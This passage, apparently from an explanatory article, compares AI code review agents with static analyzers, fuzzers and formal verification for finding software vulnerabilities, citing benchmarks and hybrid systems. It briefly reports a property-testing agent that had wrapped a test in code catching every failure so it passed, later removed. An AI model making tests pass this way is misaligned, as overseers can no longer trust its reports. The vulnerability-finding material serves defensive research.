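The other analyzers did no better than CodeQL overall. SpotBugs found 23 of the 155 Java vulnerabilities, Semgrep found 7, and Clang's analyzer found none of the 110 in C and C++. CodeQL found at most three vulnerabilities that no other tool found, all of them path traversal. The agents' warnings were also more accurate, with 46% of Codex's and 31% of Claude Code's matching a known vulnerability, compared with 3% of CodeQL's.

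Much of the gap comes from missing information about each project. To find a memory leak, a tool must identify which functions allocate memory and which free it, and large projects write their own. In one case, a function allocated a message with `nlmsg_new` and returned early after an error without freeing it. CodeQL missed the leak because its default rules didn't cover such functions. Both agents also missed it, apparently because they never picked out `nlmsg_new` in a file of more than 17,000 lines.

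Li and colleagues then gave the tools a list of each project's own allocation and freeing functions. With the list, CodeQL found 28 of the 50 leaks instead of 3, while Codex went from 34 to 45 and Claude Code from 40 to 48. CodeQL therefore needed only information that a person could write down to find more than half of the leaks it had missed. It missed many of the others because its queries assume that when a program stores a pointer in a larger structure, other code will free the memory.

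The agents made mistakes that a path-by-path analysis is designed to avoid. Claude Code marked a function in the image-processing program ImageMagick as safe because the function frees a buffer near its end, but an early return skips that line. Both agents also tended to miss flaws in larger files.

A tool can perform poorly even with a strong model. Using GPT-5.4, the research system RepoAudit found 2 of the 110 C and C++ vulnerabilities, while Codex found 66. RepoAudit follows fixed steps and asks the model to describe each path in a set format, and it often missed the flaw when a description was incomplete.

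### False alarms on current code

Tests on known flaws can't credit a tool for finding new ones, so Li and colleagues also ran the tools on recent versions of 24 projects and modules, including parts of Linux. Codex gave 44 warnings, of which 9 were false. Claude Code gave 131, of which 103 were false. The conventional analyzers had false-alarm rates of 77% or more.

Codex itself classified the warnings as real or false. People checked 621 of its classifications and agreed with 94% of them, but Codex may still have accepted too many of its own reports, so its low false-alarm rate may be an underestimate.

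A low false-alarm rate can also come from reporting very little. On the multimedia project gpac, CodeQL gave 6,345 warnings about null pointers, while Codex gave four. In a sample of 300 of CodeQL's warnings, 76% were false, mostly because they concerned functions that never return null when callers use them as the project intends. If the sample is representative, roughly 1,500 of CodeQL's warnings were genuine. Few developers would read 6,345 warnings, and many of the genuine ones may be harmless in practice, but a team that saw only Codex's list would know much less about the state of its code.

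### Where analyzers fall short, and where they keep an edge

Other comparisons show similar weaknesses in off-the-shelf rules. Neef and colleagues tested four WordPress plugins with known vulnerabilities. The free edition of Semgrep identified none of them, while the team's LLM approach identified three. *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* (2026) reports that established analyzers reached a recall of only 14% to 25% on programs that run AI agents on a user's machine. The analyzers' rules mostly target web applications and libraries, which have no close equivalent to some parts of these programs, such as the code that builds prompts or loads new skills.

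Neef and colleagues acknowledge that better rules might help, but in *LLMSec-AV* (2026), a study of software for autonomous vehicles, CodeQL and Semgrep matched no known weaknesses even with rules written for such software. The analyzer cppcheck matched one in 1,301 reports. A tool that flags enough code will hit some flaws by luck, so the researchers compared each tool with the same number of random flags. The number of flags explained only part of the language models' higher recall.

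Analyzers also miss many of the flaws in AI-written code. *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation* (2026) examined working applications that DeepSeek-V4.1-flash had generated and the researchers had successfully exploited. Semgrep flagged 32.4% of them. In another test, on programs from two Qwen models, 80% to 83% of the flagged programs were insecure, but so were 81% to 87% of all the programs, so flags placed at random would have been right about as often.

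Language models also miss some kinds of flaws. In the test of five Claude configurations by Tal and colleagues, the models were weaker than Snyk's analyzer at finding missing resource limits, insecure connections, poor type checks and pages that reveal which framework a site uses. They also missed repeated instances of path traversal. Snyk's analyzer supplied the reference list and so scored 100% by construction, so the test can't show which tool is better overall. But the pattern is plausible, because a fixed rule flags every place that matches it, while an agent may report two examples and stop.

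### A fuzzer and an AI agent on the same engine

Google runs two bug finders on new code in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine, which allows an unusually direct comparison. The fuzzer Fuzzilli generates JavaScript programs and runs them around the clock. The AI agent BigSleep reviews new changes once a day and writes a test case for each bug it finds. *Fuzzers vs. AI* (Groß, 2026) compares their reports from April to September 2026.

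The winner depends on what one counts:

| What counts | BigSleep | Fuzzilli |
|---|---|---|
| All bug reports | 441 | 316 |
| Reports labelled as vulnerabilities | 95 | 178 |
| Vulnerabilities that led to a fix, without known duplicates or intended behaviour | 45 | 37 |

Many of BigSleep's early reports concerned configuration problems with little effect on security. Fuzzilli's total included many duplicates, because two inputs that trigger the same bug can crash the program in slightly different places, and the reporting system then treats them as separate bugs.

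The vulnerabilities the two tools found overlapped by 25%. This method tends to underestimate the overlap, presumably because once one tool's report leads to a fix, the other can no longer find the bug. Groß therefore ran separate experiments on vulnerabilities reported since 2023 and estimated an overlap of about 60%.

If overlap means the share of all distinct vulnerabilities that both tools found, then at 25% BigSleep alone found about 29, Fuzzilli alone found about 21, and both found about 16. At 60%, those numbers would be about 14, 6 and 31. Without the fuzzer, Google might therefore have missed 6 to 21 vulnerabilities in six months, in an engine that runs untrusted code from every website a person visits. Groß recommends that vendors use both methods.

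The result may not carry over to other software. Fuzzilli is built for JavaScript engines, and a general-purpose fuzzer with a hastily written harness might add less to an AI review. BigSleep's automatic pipeline, meanwhile, was only months old, and its models will improve.

### What AI review has found in widely used software

Firefox was a hard test for AI review because its developers had already tested it heavily for years. In *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security*, Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues (2026) used Claude Opus 4.6 to search nearly 6,000 C++ files. After twenty minutes, the model found a use-after-free in the JavaScript engine. Three Anthropic researchers reproduced the bug before reporting it, and by then the model had produced fifty more inputs that crashed the browser. Mozilla encouraged the team to submit everything in bulk.

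In two weeks, the effort produced 112 reports and 22 vulnerabilities. Mozilla rated 14 as high severity, almost a fifth of the number of high-severity vulnerabilities it fixed in all of 2025. Most of the other reports described real crashes that didn't qualify as vulnerabilities. Finding flaws was much easier than exploiting them. In several hundred attempts, which cost about $4,000 in total, the model wrote working exploits for two of the flaws, and these worked only in a test environment without some of the browser's protections.

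The largest counts come from Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic at first gave only to selected organisations, which used it on their own software through a programme called Project Glasswing. The Next Web reports that Glasswing turned up more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity candidates in its first month. It also reports that 1,726 of them were validated, but that figure comes from a separate scan of open-source projects. The public information on Glasswing's own findings is mostly totals and anecdotes. ProPublica reporting republished by Techdirt describes a Microsoft slide that lists 90 "critical" and 141 "important" bugs Mythos had found in the collaboration software SharePoint in April 2026 alone.

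The open-source scan is better documented. The May figures below come from eWeek's *Anthropic Mythos Finds 23,019 Vulnerability Candidates as Patching Lags* and Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* (2026). The November figures come from Anthropic's dashboard (2026) and also include findings by other Claude models.

| Stage | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
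|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 1,900 | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real | 1,726 (90.8%) | 6,009 (94.2%) |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |

The 94.2% is a high rate for any bug finder, but it doesn't show how many of the 37,966 candidates are new, serious vulnerabilities. In the dashboard's glossary, Anthropic (2026) counts a finding as real even if somebody had already reported it or the maintainers won't fix it. The firms review the most serious-looking findings first, so their sample isn't random. Of the 5,087 reports, 3,225 went to maintainers without outside review.

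The model also overrates severity. By May, people had reviewed 1,752 findings that it had rated high or critical. Of these, 1,587 were real, but only 1,094 (62%) deserved the rating.

In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) denied that Mythos finds vulnerabilities better than other models do. He called the early data "fishy" and objected that Anthropic withheld details while almost none of the bugs had a patch. Maintainers have since patched hundreds of the flaws, which weakens part of this objection, though their limited time keeps the number down. Anthropic also publishes a cryptographic fingerprint of each finding it has reported or plans to report, so that outsiders can later check that it hasn't altered the details. But a fingerprint can't show that a finding is real or new. The security company VulnCheck examined the findings that Anthropic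 had revealed and found 18 that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them.

### Why logic bugs slip past fuzzers and analyzers

About two-thirds of the catalogued vulnerabilities on Anthropic's dashboard are memory errors, which fuzzers can also detect. AI review has a clearer advantage on *logic bugs*, in which a program breaks a rule about what it should do but runs without visible failure.

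A fuzzer needs an *oracle*, some way to tell a wrong result from a right one. Crashes and memory-checker alarms work as oracles for any program, but many bugs cause neither. *Finding Bugs* (matklad, 2026) gives an example from an old version of Rust's text-search library. When searching the text `zabb` for the pattern `.abb|b`, the library returned `b` instead of `zabb`, even though the whole text matches the first alternative. A fuzzer that checks only for crashes would miss this bug even if it ran this input.

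Programmers can build an oracle for a particular program. The standard approach for an algorithm is to write a slow but simple second version and compare the answers. matklad wrote a fuzzer that found the text-search bug and one more, though he admits this is weak evidence because he knew what he was looking for. *How To Fuzz for Logic Bugs?* (Drescher, 2026) works through a harder case, in which flaws let one website get around the barriers a browser puts between sites. Such oracles take thought to design, and each checks only the rules its author had in mind.

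Static analyzers also have difficulty with rules that are specific to a few applications. No C program should use memory after freeing it, so a toolmaker can write that rule once for everybody. The rule "a key for one repository must not open another" applies to only a few applications, and often nobody has written it down. A language model can often guess such a rule from names, comments and how the rest of the program behaves. Claude found a violation of the repository key rule in Gitea, a code-hosting program.

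### Four ways to look for logic bugs

Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) compares four ways of using a language model to find logic bugs, and the simplest ones worked best. The test set had 21 bugs disclosed between 2016 and 2026: nine in the database SQLite, eight in the image library image-png, and four in the compression programs zstd and Brotli.

In agentic code review, the model reads the code and investigates. In informal correctness proofs, it writes an argument in ordinary language that the code is correct, and a step it can't justify may indicate a bug. In LLM-assisted fuzzing, the model adds checks for a fuzzer to test. The fourth method uses *symbolic execution*, in which an engine runs the program on symbols instead of actual values and works out which inputs would lead to a given result.

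The researchers gave Claude Mythos 5 the unpatched code and let it submit up to 1,000 inputs per run, with three runs per bug. An input counted as a success if it produced different results in the patched and unpatched programs (Pogorelec, 2026, *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws*). In half of the trials, they also told the model which rule the bug violated.

| Method | Bugs found from the code alone | Bugs found when told the rule |
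|---|---|---|
| Agentic code review | 11 of 21 | 20 of 21 |
| Informal correctness proofs | 8 | 21 |
| LLM-driven symbolic execution | 0 | 13 |
| LLM-assisted fuzzing | 0 | 1 |

The count of 13 for symbolic execution is misleading, because the model found those bugs by reading the code and the engine confirmed only two of them. Nearly all the successes therefore came from reading. The scores may be slightly too high, because a successful input was counted as a correct understanding of the bug.

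Code review found almost twice as many bugs when the model was given the rule, which suggests that much of the difficulty is working out what the program should do. For a team that uses AI review, a short written list of such rules could help more than several extra scans. The rule barely helped the fuzzer, probably because random changes to an input rarely produce the narrow case that breaks the rule.

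Newer models did better at code review without the rule. Pogorelec reports one bug for Claude Sonnet 4.5, five for Opus 4.5 and fifteen for Mythos 5.2. Part of the gain could be memory. *Linux, к твоему контролёру есть вопросы* (Antipov, 2026) reports that the newer models remembered some of the 21 bugs when the researchers asked about them without showing any code. Memory can't explain everything, though, because the models also found 316 other bugs in the old code, and 127 of these had no known report or fix.

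One company's experience with its own code also supports this. WorkOS's *A prompt that finds deep logic bugs* (2026) describes serious logic flaws that an AI prompt found after the firm's automated tools and manual reviews had missed them.

In Anthropic's work, Claude found errors in programs meant to guarantee safety. The Linux kernel lets users load small programs into it, but first runs a static analyzer, the eBPF verifier, to reject unsafe ones. Claude found more than a hundred cases in which the verifier's analysis was wrong. In one, Antipov explains, the verifier treated a pointer as non-null after a comparison that checked only 32 of its bits. This error had been there since 2020 and could let an attacker gain higher privileges. Claude also found several dozen ways around the Rust compiler's safety rules. In one, the compiler accepts a program that uses memory after it has been released.

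A static analyzer's guarantee depends on the analyzer's own code being correct, and AI review is good at finding errors in that code. A company that keeps its sound analyzer and uses AI to look for errors in it would have a stronger guarantee. Work on proofs can also expose hidden flaws. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) mentions bugs that Claude found during such work after they had gone undetected for years.

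### Strengths and misses by class of bug

Direct comparisons exist for memory errors, injection and some logic bugs. For the other classes, the evidence consists mostly of individual finds.

Concurrency bugs are especially hard to find with any method that runs the program, because they depend on timing. Antithesis, a testing company, describes a data race in SQLite that went unnoticed from 2010 until 2026. SQLite's developers could not trigger it in normal use and had to add special test code to confirm that their fix worked. AI review has found at least one serious bug of this kind. It let any Mac user take ownership of system files, and Apple attributed it to a race condition.

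Cryptographic errors can be just as hard to notice. One function in the encryption library wolfSSL failed to check the tag that shows whether someone has tampered with a message. A program that skips this check still decrypts genuine messages correctly, so ordinary tests pass. Claude found this flaw and another that let an attacker forge certificates for any website.

| Class of bug | Demonstrated strength | Documented misses |
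|---|---|---|
| Memory errors | Fuzzing and AI review each found V8 vulnerabilities that the other missed; sound analyzers can prove some kinds absent | Codex missed 15 of 25 known use-after-frees; CodeQL, Semgrep and Clang missed all 25 |
| Injection and path traversal | AI review: Claude Code found 82 of 105 | CodeQL missed 88 of the same 105; Claude models missed repeated path traversal that Snyk's analyzer found |
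| Concurrency | Facebook's analyzer, for data races; AI review, in single cases such as the macOS flaw | A race in SQLite escaped every method in use for about 16 years |
| Access control | AI review: administrator access without a password in the chat program Rocket.Chat, and the Gitea flaw | Analyzers and fuzzers have no signal unless somebody states the rule |
| Business logic | AI review: WorkOS's flaws, and 11 of 21 logic bugs in Anthropic's test | AI review missed 10 of the 21; AI-assisted fuzzing missed all of them without the rule and 20 with it |
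| Cryptographic errors | AI review: the wolfSSL flaws | Five AI setups together missed 21 of 64 later-disclosed wolfSSL flaws of all kinds |

The business-logic row relies on indirect evidence. The bugs in Anthropic's test were in databases, image code and compression, where the right answer is fairly clear. Whether a shop should refund a discounted item at full price depends on the shop's policy, which a reviewer can't learn from the code if it isn't written there.

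### What the comparisons can't show

Benchmarks built from known vulnerabilities are biased against the tools developers already use. Suppose a project starts with 100 flaws and its analyzer catches 60 of them before release. The other 40 reach users, and researchers collect them into a benchmark. The analyzer scores 0% on that benchmark, while an AI reviewer that finds 70% of any group of flaws scores 70%. On the original 100 flaws, however, the analyzer found 60, the reviewer alone would have found 70, and the two together would have found 88.

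The same bias affects the bugs that AI review finds in heavily fuzzed software such as Firefox. The bugs left there are mostly ones that years of fuzzing had failed to reach, so finding them shows that AI review adds something to fuzzing, but not that it would have found the thousands of bugs that fuzzers had already found. Researchers could test that by running both methods on code that neither had yet checked, as Groß roughly did with new changes to V8.

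Descriptions of the bugs may also have been in the models' training data. Ben Asher and colleagues found that Opus 4.6 could reproduce many old Firefox vulnerabilities, but they didn't know how far to trust the result, so they turned to the current version of Firefox. The same doubt applies to the 265 vulnerabilities that Li and colleagues took from published collections. It matters less for their 24 current projects, since 21 of the versions they used were newer than the models' reported training data.

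A tool's true recall depends on the unknown total number of bugs, which the overlap between two tools can help to estimate. If two tools find bugs independently, then

total ≈ (found by the first × found by the second) / found by both

For V8, with counts of 45 and 37 vulnerabilities, this gives an estimated total of about 104 if 16 are in common and about 54 if 31 are. BigSleep's recall would be 43% in the first case and 84% in the second. Both figures are probably too high because the formula assumes independence, but some bugs are easier than others for every tool, which makes the overlap larger and the estimated total too small.

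Unknown bugs also distort precision. Many benchmarks count a report that matches no known flaw as a false alarm, although it may describe a real bug that nobody has confirmed. *LLMSec-AV* treats its precision figures as lower bounds for this reason.

Few of the comparisons hold cost constant. Groß didn't compute a cost per bug, because Google hadn't tuned either system for it. In the tests by Li and colleagues, scanning a single project with one of the research systems cost up to $1,248, and the longest scan took more than three days. Both figures come from models that are now old. A fairer test would give each method the same budget, including the hours people spend reading its reports.

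None of these studies included a sound analyzer such as Astrée or a finished formal proof, so the poor scores of CodeQL, Semgrep, SpotBugs and Clang's analyzer are not a reason to drop sound analysis or formal proof. Counting bugs found would also undervalue both methods. For example, the interval analysis of the ten-slot array would score zero in every table above because the loop had no bug to find.

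## How AI is used inside static analyzers and fuzzers

Companies can combine AI with the older tools by having a language model do the parts of static analysis and fuzzing that people used to do by hand, such as writing rules, sorting alarms or preparing code for a fuzzer. These combinations often find more bugs or save many hours of reading, but some of them lose the older tool's guarantee. The guarantee holds if a program checks whatever the model supplies, because the model's mistakes then only waste time. Without that check, a mistake can hide a bug.

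### Rules written by a language model

For taint analysis, someone must label the functions that are *sources*, where untrusted data comes in, and those that are *sinks*, the sensitive operations that such data must not reach unchecked. CodeQL comes with hand-written labels for more than 360 Java library modules, but it can't find a flaw that depends on an unlabelled function.

CodeQL missed a flaw in cron-utils, a Java library that handles schedules, because it had no label for the function `buildConstraintViolationWithTemplate`. When a user enters an invalid schedule, the library copies it into an error message and passes the message to this function. The function runs any code expression it finds in the message, so an attacker can enter a command instead of a schedule.

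In *IRIS* (Li, Dutta and Naik, 2024), a language model writes the labels for CodeQL's taint analysis. CodeQL first lists the library functions that a project calls and the parameters of the project's own public functions. The model labels those that could be sources or sinks for a given type of flaw, and CodeQL runs its usual analysis with the new labels. The model then reads each path that CodeQL reports and discards those that look harmless. On cron-utils, CodeQL reported eight paths, and the model discarded five false ones and kept the real flaw.

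In a test on 120 Java projects with one known vulnerability each, IRIS with GPT-4 found 55, and CodeQL alone found 27. IRIS's false report rate averaged about 85%, 5 percentage points lower than CodeQL's. GPT-4 is long outdated, and a current model would probably label more functions correctly.

Nothing in IRIS checks the model's labels, so if the model overlooks a sink, CodeQL reports nothing about it. CodeQL didn't guarantee finding every vulnerability before IRIS either. Too many labels can also be a problem. *QLCoder* (2025) reports that some IRIS queries contained so many sources and sinks that they ran out of memory.

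In other systems, the model writes the whole rule. KNighter, one of the eleven tools that Li, Jiang and colleagues compared, turns a commit that fixed a vulnerability into a new checker for Clang's static analyzer. QLCoder writes complete CodeQL queries from public records of known vulnerabilities. It succeeded for 31 of 48 path traversal flaws and 12 of 20 code injections, but for only 2 of 10 flaws in authentication, authorization and permissions, where the rules differ between applications. According to *Less Is More* (2026), QLCoder's agent did worse when it could compile and run queries without limit, because it did so too often.

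In *ARQ* (2026), an agent refines an existing CodeQL query for C or C++ by checking it against small contrasting programs. The agent writes these programs and runs them under memory checkers to confirm how each behaves. This catches many bad rules, but a query that handles every test program correctly can still miss flaws in other code.

When a model writes a rule and somebody saves it, the analyzer applies that same rule on every run, even though the model might write a different one tomorrow. The results are therefore reproducible, unlike an LLM reviewer's, and people can read and correct the rule.

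### Guesses that a program can check

A sound analyzer can use an AI model's suggestions without losing its guarantee if it can prove them. *Soundness Checking of Taint Flow Models* (Kishor, Nicolet and Dodds, 2026) describes such a system, built at Amazon Web Services for Go programs. The model summarizes each difficult function by listing which inputs can pass data to which outputs, so the taint analysis doesn't have to work through the function's code. But a summary that omits a real flow would make the analysis miss leaks, so a checker has to prove that every omitted flow is impossible.

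One of their examples is a function that takes a logger and a web request, logs the request and returns an error if something goes wrong. The model guesses that data flows only from the request to the logger. Four flows are conceivable, so the checker has to rule out the other three:

- **From the request or the logger to the returned value.** The function always returns either nothing or a fixed piece of text, so neither flow is possible.
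- **From the logger back to the request.** The checker looks at the functions called along the way and finds that the one that uses the logger never modifies the request.

The checker therefore accepts the summary. If the model had left out a real flow, the proof would have failed and the checker would have rejected the summary. A bad guess by the model can slow the analysis or add false positives, but it can't cause the analysis to miss a flow.

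On six Go projects, the checker proved the summaries sound for 93% of 2,535 methods. This figure is less impressive than it seems because for more than 2,000 methods, the model gave the most cautious summary possible, in which every input can reach every output, and such a summary needs no proof. The larger gain was in speed. The analysis of three of the projects ran past its 30-minute limit without summaries, but each finished in less than four minutes with them, including the check. The summaries added no false alarms.

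The guarantee holds only if the program has no data races or unsafe memory operations and the call graph includes every call. The call graphs from the Java tools that Rafieian, Hicks and Wei examined often missed some. The analysis also ignores indirect leaks, such as an error that reveals whether a request was empty. Each proof applies to one version of one application, so the checker, but not the model, has to run again after every change.

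### What an alarm filter throws away

Many teams would like a model to dismiss false alarms, because reading them takes so long. In *Flaw And Order*, a talk from the security company CyberArk, Kosman counted 90,288 CodeQL alerts on curl, Redis, Linux and FFmpeg. At three minutes each, they would take one person more than 4,500 hours to read.

Kosman's filter, Vulnhalla, gives the model each alert and lets it look up related functions and definitions. It also makes the model answer set questions before it decides, such as how large each buffer is and whether any check limits what goes into it. The talk gives results for four CodeQL rules:

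| CodeQL rule | Alerts | Left after filtering | Real among those left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program ignores whether `scanf` read its input successfully | 549 | 162 | 101 |
| Program checks the result of `scanf` incorrectly | 52 | 19 | 1 |
| Copy limited by the size of the source, not the destination | 189 | 16 | 2 |
| `scanf` reads text with no length limit | 84 | 42 | 35 |

The filter removed 73% of the alerts, and 58% of the rest were real. The effort led to eight published vulnerabilities in two days for $80. But Kosman doesn't say how many of the 635 discarded alerts were real, so we can't tell how many bugs the filter missed.

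A made-up example shows how filtering alarms with a model affects a sound analyzer's guarantee. Suppose the analyzer raises 1,000 alarms, 50 of them real, and the model removes 90% of the false alarms while keeping 96% of the real ones.

| | Real bugs | False alarms | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raised by the analyzer | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |
| Kept by the filter | 48 | 95 | 143 |
| Discarded by the filter | 2 | 855 | 857 |

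At three minutes per alarm, the filter cuts the reading time from 50 hours to about 7. A team that checked all 1,000 alarms and fixed the 50 bugs would know that no bug of that class remained. Although the analyzer is still sound, the filtered result isn't, because two real bugs are among the 857 alarms that nobody reads.

The filter could still be the right choice for a busy team. In seven hours, someone reading the unfiltered alarms in random order would get through about 143 and find about 7 bugs, compared with 48 bugs after filtering. A sound analyzer's guarantee helps only teams that deal with all their alarms, which many teams never do.

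### Letting the analyzer decide

Actual filters can discard many more than 4% of the real bugs. In *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Program Analysis, Part III: Mostly Harmless LLMs*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested several filters on 200 warnings about drivers in Android's version of the Linux kernel. Forty of the warnings were real bugs.

One of the bugs is easy to mistake for a false alarm, and both an earlier LLM filter and a human reviewer had dismissed the warning about it. The driver rejects any count above 16 and then uses the count to fill a 16-slot array. But the count is a 64-bit number, and the driver stores it in a 32-bit variable after the check. An attacker can send −4,294,967,279, which passes the check because it is negative. Cutting it to 32 bits turns it into 17, so the loop writes past the end of the array.

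Dismissing a warning safely requires showing that no input can trigger the error. A sound analyzer can do this, but a precise analysis of a whole kernel takes too long. The research system EVIDENT avoids analyzing the whole kernel by having a language model write an *analysis harness*, a small C program that sets up the objects the driver needs and calls the suspicious code. Eva, a sound analyzer based on abstract interpretation, then determines whether the error can happen in that program, so the model never decides whether a warning is false.

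This isn't quite enough, because the model could write a harness in which the bug can't occur. If it assumed that the count was between 0 and 16, Eva would correctly find no error in the harness, while the real driver would still have one. EVIDENT therefore requires every number in the harness to cover the full range of its type. It also runs three checks before it accepts Eva's result:

1. The harness must not narrow an input before the driver's own code begins.
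2. Eva must actually reach the operation that the warning is about.
3. The harness must not skip an intermediate step that the warning lists and then reach a later one.

If a check fails, the model gets an explanation and tries again. EVIDENT discards a warning only if the harness passes all three checks and Eva rules out the error. It keeps all other warnings for a person to review, including those where Eva runs out of time.

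The table compares EVIDENT with other filters and with weakened versions of itself, all using GPT-5.5. BugLens is an earlier research system in which the model decides.

| Method | False alarms removed (of 160) | Real bugs discarded (of 40) |
|---|---|---|
| Codex | 124 | 18 |
| Codex, told to avoid discarding real bugs | 123 | 11 |
| BugLens | 127 | 14 |
| EVIDENT without checks, model chooses the inputs | 116 | 9 |
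| EVIDENT without checks, inputs cover their full range | 99 | 1 |
| EVIDENT, but the model makes the final decision | 98 | 4 |
| EVIDENT | 102 | 0 |

Telling Codex to be careful helped, but it still discarded 28% of the real bugs, which would be 14 of the 50 in the example with 1,000 alarms. Giving GPT-5.5 the final decision after Eva had finished made the result worse on both counts. For three of the four bugs it discarded, its reasoning about how C handles integers was wrong. GPT-5.5 relied too little on the analyzer, the opposite of the error Liu and Gao found in many of the models they tested, which relied too much on the analyzer's assurances.

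EVIDENT scored lower than BugLens on overall accuracy, 71% to 76.5%. Accuracy is a poor measure here because it treats an extra false alarm as equal to a missed bug. EVIDENT's main drawback is reading time, since people still have to review 98 of the 200 warnings. Each warning also takes about $0.50 in model fees and ten minutes of computing.

EVIDENT doesn't restore a complete guarantee, because its checks look for known mistakes in the harness and can't prove that the harness preserves every way to trigger the bug. Losing none of 40 bugs is encouraging, and EVIDENT also lost none with three other models. But a filter that lost 5% of real bugs would have about a 13% chance of losing none of 40. The researchers had also developed the checks on the same 200 warnings, although with a different model. A team that needs certainty would still have to review the harnesses, which are at least code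 that anyone can inspect and rerun.

### Symbolic execution and bounded proofs

Symbolic execution also scales poorly, because the engine has to follow both branches at each test of an unknown input, such as `x > 16`. Thirty independent tests in a row give about a billion paths, so someone has to choose which part of the program to examine and what to assume about the rest. A model can make those choices, but the gains so far are uneven. In Anthropic's test with 21 logic bugs, model-driven symbolic execution found none of them when given only the code.

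The results are better for *bounded model checking*, a related technique that examines every path up to a fixed number of loop iterations. Engineers usually apply it to one component at a time, and a report from Amazon Web Services gives a pace of about 1,500 lines of code per person-month. *AutoSOUP* (Amusuo, Le Lievre and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to automate the work of preparing a component for checking. A fixed procedure determines the next step and gives the model small tasks, such as describing a function outside the component. Program-analysis tools check each answer before the procedure uses it.

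A proof about a component can miss a bug if it assumes too much about the component's inputs. In one of AutoSOUP's examples, a loop that copies n records into an array runs once too often because the programmer wrote `i <= n` instead of `i < n`. If the array has ten slots and n is 10, the last write lands outside it. A proof that assumes n is below 10 succeeds and hides the bug, while one that assumes n is at most 10 exposes it, as long as the checker follows the loop for all eleven iterations. AutoSOUP starts with loose assumptions, tightens them when they lead to errors that can't occur in the real program, and checks the tightened versions against the code that calls the component.

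On 177 components from four operating systems for small devices, AutoSOUP completed verification of 93% of its targets and exposed 66.7% of the known vulnerabilities. These figures are 38.7% and 28.5% higher than those of the next best systems. A completed proof rules out memory errors only within the chosen code, loop limits and assumptions, and it doesn't cover components that threads share. AutoSOUP missed a third of the known vulnerabilities, so a team should read those assumptions before relying on a proof.

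### Fuzz harnesses and properties to test

Fuzzers don't guarantee that they will find every bug, so using a model in one carries less risk than using it in a static analyzer that does. The main obstacle to fuzzing new code is often writing the fuzz harness, which takes a person hours or days. Google's OSS-Fuzz-Gen has a model write the harness, returns any compiler errors to the model to fix, and then runs the fuzzer to see whether it reaches new code. In November 2024, Google reported that these harnesses had added coverage to 272 open-source C and C++ projects and found 26 new vulnerabilities, including one in OpenSSL that had probably been there for two decades.

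A bad harness can still waste time by calling a function in a way no real program would. It can also run for weeks without reaching the important code, but a coverage report will show that. A good harness remains useful long after the model has finished writing it, and each new run needs only computing time.

A model can also write the oracles that a fuzzer needs to find logic bugs. In *property-based testing*, a programmer states a rule that should hold for every valid input, and a tool generates inputs that might break it. For a sorting function, the rule could be that no item is smaller than the one before it. *Finding bugs across the Python ecosystem with Claude and property-based testing*, by Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues, describes an agent that works out such rules from names, comments and documentation, then writes and runs the tests. The agent checks whether the code or the test is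 wrong when a test fails, and whether the test is too weak when it passes. One test had passed only because the agent had wrapped it in code that caught every failure. After the agent removed the wrapper, the test found a bug.

The agent also found that NumPy, the standard Python library for numerical work, sometimes returned negative numbers from a distribution that has only positive ones. NumPy's maintainers accepted a fix from the researchers. The agent made 984 reports across more than 100 packages. People reviewed 50 of them and judged 56% valid and 32% both valid and worth reporting. Of the reports the model ranked highest, 86% were valid. These figures are for Claude Opus 4.1, a 2025 model.

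Anthropic's later test makes this look less promising, because AI-assisted fuzzing found none of its 21 logic bugs without being told the rule. However, Maaz and colleagues counted any bug found across more than 100 packages, while Anthropic's test required finding particular bugs in a few mature programs.

The agent can also guess the wrong rule. It reported that a date library sometimes placed Easter on a day other than Sunday. The maintainers replied that this was intended, because the dates came from a different calendar. A failed property test shows that the code broke the stated rule, but people still have to decide whether the rule was right.

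### The AI Cyber Challenge

The largest public test of these hybrid systems was the AI Cyber Challenge, a two-year competition run by DARPA, the US military's research agency. In the final, which ended in August 2025, seven systems working without human help searched real open-source projects for planted vulnerabilities and tried to repair them. To score for finding a flaw, a system had to supply an input that triggered it.

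DARPA reported that the systems together found 54 planted vulnerabilities, 86% of the total, and patched 43 of them. In the semifinal a year earlier, the figure for vulnerabilities found was 37%. The systems also found 18 vulnerabilities that nobody had planted. The average cost per task was about $152. Team Atlanta won with a system that combined language models with fuzzing, symbolic execution and static analysis. The security company Trail of Bits came second with Buttercup, in which a model writes promising inputs for a conventional fuzzer.

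The final shows that hybrids worked well with the models of 2025, but it didn't measure how much each part contributed. It also favoured flaws that an input can visibly trigger, which suits fuzzers. The finalists had to release their systems as open source, and that same month Trail of Bits published a version of Buttercup that runs on a laptop. Models have improved so much since then that an ordinary coding agent might now find many of the same flaws, but it would still need a way to run the program for its reports to meet the competition's standard.

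### Building new tools for an unfamiliar machine

AI can also create rigorous tools where none existed. *Auditing in the age of (good enough) AI* (Dahlgren, 2026) describes how Trail of Bits prepared to review the core library of Miden, a virtual machine that runs a program and produces a cryptographic proof that the program ran correctly, without revealing private data. The library is written in a new assembly language that had almost no tools. Trail of Bits spent the six months before the code was ready having AI agents build the tools from scratch.

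Within a few days, Claude produced a working prototype that let reviewers navigate the code in an ordinary editor. The largest job was a decompiler, which turns the assembly code into something easier to read and took several months and more than 100 AI-written commits. Many procedures don't declare how many inputs they take, and two branches of the same procedure can leave different numbers of values behind, so a decompiler that accepted everything would sometimes have to guess. The team chose to support only a well-defined part of the language and translate it correctly. Agents repeatedly compared random procedures with their translations, and each error they found became a permanent test.

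The agents also built a static analyzer and a model of the virtual machine in Lean, a language with its own proof checker. The Lean work produced 95 machine-checked proofs that procedures in the library behave correctly. Together, the tools found real security problems. In one, the library accepted a value without validating it, which could have let an attacker forge signatures and steal funds from account holders.

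This account comes from the firm that sold the review, and nobody ran a second review without the tools for comparison. The proofs also depend on the accuracy of the Lean model. Still, the review added tools instead of displacing them. Miden had almost none before, and its developers now have a static analyzer and a set of proofs they can run again. Anthropic has since done similar work, using Claude to prove security properties of 123 open-source libraries.

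### Whether fuzzing still pays

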